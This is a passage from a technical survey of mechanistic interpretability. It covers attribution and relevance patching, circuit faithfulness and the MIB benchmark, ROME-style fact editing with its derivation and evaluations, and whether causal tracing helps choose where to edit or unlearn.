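Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the three passes but changes the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its inputs. The method treats attention weights and the scale factors in normalisation layers as constants. In MLP layers, it replaces the local slope with the ratio of a neuron's output to its input.

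RelP and attribution patching were both compared with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the task with Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP did better in all eight models tested, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with the largest gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream. The test covered only one task with one sentence structure, but the near-zero correlation shows that the plain gradient can fail badly in a deep network.

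### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error itself. If $\delta = a' - a$ is the change in the activation and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the attribution-patching estimate, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. This matrix is too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass.

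In the S-shaped example, the curvature comes from the function right after the activation. Zhang and Wang found that in real models, most of the curvature arises further downstream. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse.

They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

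| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on names except in Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that a single step overshot. But it hardly helps with facts, where the error stays around 50% in both larger models. Gradient-based estimates are therefore still a poor substitute for true patching when trying to find where a model recalls a fact.

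Averaging gradients was about as accurate as the five-step correction on most of the smaller models. But Zhang and Wang repeated the averaging separately for each head, which would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with eight billion parameters. EAP-IG avoids this repetition by blending the inputs once for all edges.

A large curvature term relative to the estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. In GPT-2, one attention head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. This ratio flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

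### What makes a circuit faithful

Accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee that the selected edges work together. The standard test is faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the activations on all edges outside the circuit with corrupted ones. If $m$ is the metric, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with everything corrupted, then

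$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model, −1 with everything corrupted, and 2.4 with only the circuit intact. The circuit recovers 3.4 of the 4-point gap, so its faithfulness is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for that level with 1 to 2% of the edges.

By this measure, averaging gradients didn't always help. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6 when the metric was logit difference, while circuits from true patching soon passed 0.8.

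Many earlier studies judged a circuit by its overlap with a known one, but this can mislead. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". Their overlap was 0.58, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories.

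A circuit can score well on faithfulness while lacking components that suppress the right answer, because leaving them out helps performance. The score is also unstable when the clean and corrupted results are close together. For one multiple-choice question, Wu and Barez measured −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 with the corrupted question and 0.10 for the circuit. The formula gives a faithfulness of 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance. They propose a score between 0 and 1 that penalises deviations in either direction, and this circuit gets 0.

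They then searched for circuits that explain a single answer. They generated nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's answer to the original. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges scored about 0.6 on average. Picking the best of ten inflates the score, but the best of ten random circuits of the same size scored only about 0.2 on the astronomy questions.

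### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, most studies chose their own tasks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with hidden test data and public leaderboards. Its four tasks are the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and also include a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

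The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so a method can't benefit from a lucky choice of threshold. The area under the resulting curve is larger when a method finds components that help performance. The area between the curve and 1 measures how closely the circuits match the model, including its mistakes.

Attribution methods and methods that use gradient descent to learn which edges to switch off did best, with EAP-IG having the best average. A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular concept within an activation. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples, did best on this part, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports further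 gains from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects varied between examples.

These rankings depend on how the benchmark corrupts its prompts. A circuit explains the difference between an original prompt and a corrupted one, so changing the corrupted prompt changes what the circuit explains. For multiple-choice questions, some corrupted versions only change the labels of the options. Wu and Barez argue that this mostly finds edges that match an answer to its label. They replaced the question and kept the options to find edges that connect the question to the options.

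### Different circuits, same mechanism?

If different inputs yield different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the search may be picking arbitrarily among equivalent connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a sequence of words repeats and the model has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, running three separate extractions for each frequency range.

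In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency range shared on average only 39% of their combined edges, compared with 37% for two circuits from different ranges, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all conditions and added those found for only one frequency range. The added edges improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own range. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. A shorter study of verb agreement gave similar results. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

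Many studies would miss this pattern because they keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any one of them is in the circuit. This makes an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about fast methods. In models with 160 million parameters or more, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits with the same number of edges. EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so its top edges may not form a connected path from input to output. ACDC instead tests each edge with the earlier removals in place. The whole extraction with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours, on models that are small by current standards.

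Other differences between circuits may be real. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of one to eight digits. The edges' importance scores fell into about five families, depending for example on whether the first or the second number was longer. For some combinations of lengths, swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the sum is the same.

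Sun compared scores but didn't test whether one family's circuit also works on another's problems, so some of the variation may be as harmless as in the copying task. A real difference in mechanism is more plausible for addition, though, because Gemma's accuracy changed along with its circuits, while word frequency made little difference to accuracy in the larger Pythia models. Running each family's circuit on the others' problems would test this directly.

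## How is a single stored fact rewritten?

Model editing means changing a network's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. Meng and colleagues tested their lookup-table hypothesis with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). If the hypothesis is right, changing the weights of one middle MLP layer should be enough to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. An edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL, and many later methods build on ROME.

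### An MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the arithmetic of an MLP layer. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, a row of the first matrix, which determines which inputs activate it. It also has a value $v_i$, a column of the second matrix, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. Leaving out constant terms,

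$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

The researchers tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated it most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the fragments for every neuron. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to fragments about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the actual next word of the neuron's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

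However, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. This is a reason not to look for a fact in one neuron, but researchers still study neurons individually. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders.

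Meng and colleagues instead treat the activations of all the neurons in a layer as one key $k$, and the layer's output as the value $v$. The second matrix, $W$, is then the whole memory, and computing $Wk$ looks up the value for $k$. If the columns of $K$ are the stored keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, a good memory minimizes the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$.

### Finding the key and the value

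The key has to represent the subject. ROME reads it at the subject's last token, "Tower", but the activations there also depend on the words before the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore put various short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and average the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on their benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

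The value has to make the model answer "Rome", and gradient descent finds it. The algorithm replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the network run, and adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $o^*$ is the new answer, and $p'$ is the phrase "Eiffel Tower is a". The first term is small when "Rome" is likely. The KL term penalises changes in how the model continues $p'$, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and doesn't change the weights. Its result is $v_*$.

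The penalty doesn't always work. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift".

### The smallest change that stores the pair

ROME now looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

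$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that $W$ is already the best memory for the old pairs, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Handling the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$, gives $\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, so

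$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The expression for $\Lambda$ follows from requiring that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Its numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output.

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which records how strongly neurons tend to be active together. Nobody can list every key a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys that arise when the model processes Wikipedia articles. Only the relative sizes of $C$'s entries matter, because any overall scale factor cancels out.

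For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ multiplied by a single number, $(C^{-1}k_*) \cdot k$. Every change is therefore parallel to $\Lambda$, and a key keeps its old value only if this number is zero. The edit is called "rank-one" because the change to the weight matrix is the product of one column and one row.

### An edit in two dimensions

Take a memory that returns every key unchanged, so $W$ is the identity matrix, and suppose that the stored keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then

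$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should map $k_* = (1, 0)$ to $v_* = (0, 1)$. This gives $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$, and the gap $v_* - Wk_*$ is (−1, 1). Dividing the gap by $\tfrac{2}{3}$ gives $\Lambda = (-1.5, 1.5)$, so

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

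The table also gives the result of replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, as some later work does:

| Key | Old value | New value | New value without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |

The edit preserves the value of the key (1, 2) but changes the value of (0, 1), even though (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key. This is how an edit affects other facts. The formula produces a small error at (0, 1) because that reduces a larger error at (1, 1). The squared errors on these two stored keys add up to 1 with $C$ and to 2 without it.

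### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. They chose false statements because a model may already find a true one likely, which makes the edit too easy. There are three standard measures:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
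- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the old answer, which is correct there, is still the more probable. After the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move, and MEND, a separate network trained to produce edits:

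| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
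| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every method can make the model repeat the new answer. Fine-tuning also changes the answers for similar subjects. Constraining the fine-tuning protects those subjects, but the edit then doesn't carry over to other wordings of the prompt. Only ROME does well on all three measures. Training MEND on CounterFact itself raised its generalization on GPT-2 XL to 97.0% but cut its specificity to 5.5%.

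The generated text fits this pattern. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician". It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. When MEND made the same edit, the model moved Millikan to medicine as well. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

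These measures are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not than every other word. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted an edit as successful only if the model gave the new answer. By that standard, ROME on GPT-J still succeeded on 99.8% of the edited CounterFact prompts, but on 86.6% of rephrased ones. It did about as well on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. On OPT-13B it succeeded on only 36.9% and 2.9%, because the formula uses the inverse of $C$, which did not exist for that model.

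### Learned editors and external memories

ROME belongs to the locate-then-edit family, which chooses a site in the network and computes a change to its weights. Learned editors such as MEND and the earlier Knowledge Editor train a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. This training takes hours or days, but each edit then takes about a tenth of a second. Other methods leave the weights alone and keep the edits in an external memory. SERAC stores them in a list, and a classifier checks whether a question concerns one of them. If so, a separate small model answers it. GRACE replaces activations with stored ones when an input comes close to an earlier edit, and IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues on GPT-J and CounterFact, SERAC scored about 99% or more on all three measures, while IKE left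 only 35.6% of unrelated answers unchanged.

### Edits that follow the subject's name

CounterFact's specificity prompts test facts about other subjects, so they can't detect damage to other facts about the edited subject. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), ROME changes Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. When prompted for Messi's club, the edited model outputs Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

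They added a measure for this that uses other facts about the subject that the unedited model gets right. After a ROME edit, the correct answer was still more probable than the newly inserted one in only 41.1% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2 7B. These figures may understate the damage. In the Messi example, the test compares "FC Barcelona" only with "Chinese", so it could miss the switch to Shanghai Shenhua.

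This happens because ROME reads the key at the subject, "Messi". The vector there doesn't depend on later words, so the key is the same whether the sentence goes on to language or to football. Liu and colleagues tried editing at the last token of the relation instead, in a later layer. This seems to reduce spillover onto other facts about the same subject but increase it onto other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the new measure rose from 41.1% to 78.5%, but specificity for other subjects fell from 76.0% to 68.6% and generalization fell from 96.4% to 71.5%.

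An edit can also be too narrow, because the key depends on the particular name. When Yao and colleagues replaced the subject with an alias or synonym, ROME's success rate on GPT-J was 37.4%. IKE reached 88.8%, presumably because it puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can link both names to the same subject.

### The reversed fact

Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because a question that doesn't mention the Space Needle never produces its key.

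Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* with a benchmark called BAKE. For example, if an edit makes Paris the capital of England, the model should answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. With AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, Llama-3 8B recalled 98.45% of the edits in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse. IKE reached 51.78% in reverse. Yao and colleagues had reported 46.4% for ROME on reversed questions in GPT-J, much higher than AlphaEdit's result. Part of the gap may arise because BAKE excludes cases in which the model already gave the desired answer before the edit.

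Earlier work had found the same problem with fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. Some recent results suggest that the problem depends on how a model represents facts. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of relations. Some came to represent a relation roughly as a matrix linking two entities, and in those models an edit carried over to the reversed fact.

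Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that can fill in hidden words anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. In these models, the first attention layer mixes the relation into the subject's vector, so the key depends on both subject and relation. Their editor averages keys over many partly hidden versions of one statement and stores a separate pair for the reverse direction. On BAKE's reversed questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another.

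Even this success involves two stored associations. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) takes a similar view of models whose training lets them answer in both directions. The paper's probe results and distance measurements fit two separate entries better than one shared fact.

### Several edits to one subject

The key depends almost entirely on the subject, so two facts about the same person have nearly the same key but need different values. A matrix can't return two outputs for one input. If ROME makes the edits one after another, the later edit overwrites the earlier one. If a method inserts both at once by minimising squared error, the result tends towards an average of the two values, which may produce neither answer.

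CounterFact hardly tests how edits to the same subject affect each other, because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, S²RKE, that averages 4.9 facts per subject. In its experiments, an early edit did much worse when a later one concerned the same subject, but only with ROME and related methods. The similarity between the two edits' keys was close to its maximum of 1.

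In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) inserted 100 facts at once with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts. In Llama-3 8B, 99% of the edits worked when each fact had its own subject, but 38% worked when all 100 were about "John Smith". Success fell sharply even when only two facts shared a subject. They raised the 38% to 71% by searching for one value that gives the right answer for all of a subject's facts.

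Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that the model recalls these merged edits when prompted with the wording used for the edit, but often fails when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. They measured how far the layer's output in Qwen2.5-7B can stray from the stored value before the model loses the fact. This distance averaged 92.9 for single edits and only 23.3 for merged ones. Rewording the prompt moved the output by an average of 26.1, just beyond the average limit for merged edits.

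They attribute much of this movement to $C$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which ordinary keys vary little, so a small change in wording can have a large effect. In the two-dimensional example, a shift of the key along (1, −1) changes the output three times as much as a shift of the same length along (1, 1). Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the average movement from 26.1 to 17.4.

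Their method, RoSE, makes this replacement and also searches for the value with several phrasings of each fact. On instruction-style questions from S²RKE, it compares with merged editing as follows:

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Unrelated facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
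| Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Dropping $C$ removes the term meant to protect other facts, yet the scores for unrelated facts hardly fell. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the keys of different subjects are already almost at right angles, with an average similarity of about 0.04 in their sample. That argument doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject, which share the same key. RoSE also needs all the edits to a subject at once, so it can't add a new fact about that subject later.

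## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to change it?

ROME and related methods rest on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues didn't locate each fact separately for ROME, but averaged causal tracing results over many facts, chose one layer per model (layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J), and made every edit there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the assumption holds for individual facts. If it does, editing a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates in that layer.

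### Testing the link fact by fact

Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each prompt, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token as a fraction of the total effect. For many facts, this effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. Their measure of success was how much of the possible gain in probability the new answer $o^*$ achieved:

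$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

If an edit raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

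These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The choice of layer explained less of the variance in scores on paraphrased prompts (27.9%), and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

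### Other kinds of edit

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried four tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely. The table gives the share of variance in rewrite score that the layer explains alone, followed by the share when the tracing effect is added:

| Goal of the edit | ROME (%) | Fine-tuning five layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
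| Insert a false answer | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Make the true answer likely despite a noisy subject | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

The last task has little practical use, but it is the closest to causal tracing, and it produced the largest gain, 3.2 points. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

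The experiments covered short English prompts and two models with at most six billion parameters.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing is suited to a different question than where to edit, but they don't conclude that it is wrong. Tracing finds activations that carry a fact during recall, while an edit only has to be made somewhere it can override the model's answer.

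Because every layer adds to the residual stream, there may be many such places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 5 to 9 together add 4 to the score for "Paris", and that layer 15 adds nothing to the score of any city. Restoring layer 15's output in a corrupted run then has no effect. But an editor can change layer 15 so that it adds 6 to the score for "Rome", and the model will now answer "Rome" even though layers 5 to 9 still add 4 to the score for "Paris".

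If this is right, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact, so ROME's success gives less support to the lookup-table hypothesis.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated the problem using truthfulness instead of single facts. Following earlier work, they used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a simple vector to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But random sets often did just as well when Wang and Veitch used gradient descent to find the best possible edit for each set, which weakens the evidence that the chosen heads are special. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning across all layers, though none of the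 five heads had high probe accuracy.

Tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit than for choosing which layer. ROME works better on average at the last subject token, where the early tracing peak lies, than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

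### One layer for every fact

There may also be little to gain from choosing a different layer for each fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 100% with the best layer for each fact and 98.7% with one fixed layer. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, at 89.0% against 82.6%. These comparisons favour the separate layers because the researchers picked those layers after seeing which edits worked.

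Choosing a good fixed layer matters more. The layer that average causal tracing selected reached 94.2% on CounterFact and only 68.9% on WikiBio. Datta and colleagues propose a cheaper way to choose. For each layer $\ell$, they compute the gradient $g_\ell$ of the model's loss on the old answer $o_i$ and on the new answer $o_i^*$, and add up the dot products over a sample of facts:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sum_i g_\ell(o_i) \cdot g_\ell(o_i^*)$$

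The layer with the highest score reached 95.9% on CounterFact and 74.8% on WikiBio. Tracing still did better than choosing layers at random, so its averages contain some useful information about the model.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. This is only an anecdote, but an editing method that relied on such results would change a different layer for each phrasing.

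Choosing layers for each input has produced mixed results elsewhere. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three strategies for choosing layers in Gemma 3. Selecting them for each input gave 96.0% efficacy, compared with 95.2% for causal tracing and 94.8% for using the last three layers. But its generalization was lower, at 91.1% against 93.3% and 93.1% for the other two strategies.

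Several recent editing methods don't locate individual facts. *Moir* (2026) uses average tracing results to choose one range of layers per model. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) chooses where to fine-tune by experiment, and reports success with 100,000 edits and with models of up to 72 billion parameters. *UltraEdit* (2025) doesn't even require identifying which words are the subject.

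The number of layers edited may matter when a model has to combine the new fact with another one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing an edit into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

### Targeting the layers that look a fact up

An edit that only overrides the output leaves the old fact in the network, and a different question or further training might bring it back. This matters particularly for unlearning, which aims to remove chosen information from a trained model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that a better account of how the network retrieves a fact helps with unlearning, even though causal tracing does not.

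Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing, which measure only effects on the output, tend to select components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, and to miss the earlier MLP layers that look it up. To find the lookup layers for athletes' sports, they trained probes throughout the network and chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

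They fine-tuned the selected parts of three models with seven to nine billion parameters to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. The lookup, tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights. Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new sport more often than after edits to any other selection, by over 40 percentage points.

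The researchers then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models recovered up to 63% of the information they had supposedly lost after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also found much less of the original information in the early layers after the lookup edits. This is less surprising, since the researchers had used probes to help choose those layers.

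The advantage was small when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing for any method, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish between them. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, and found that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model.

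Circuits seem to help less. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning only the 800 weight matrices selected by a circuit search with fine-tuning 800 random ones. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, both did better than updating all the weights, but the circuit was not substantially better than the random selection. In unlearning experiments, the circuit helped slightly with biological knowledge (73.6% forgotten, against 71.6% for the random selection) and hardly at all with the skill of continuing repeated sequences (95.5% against 95.2%).

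Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training, which moves the circuit, particularly its attention components. A circuit found before training is therefore partly out of date by the end. Using the circuit from an already fine-tuned model worked better, but this requires training the model first.

### Facts planted in known weights

In all these experiments, a poor result could mean that location doesn't matter or that the method found the wrong location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this by controlling where the information was stored. They trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning methods then had to remove three groups' details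 and keep the rest.

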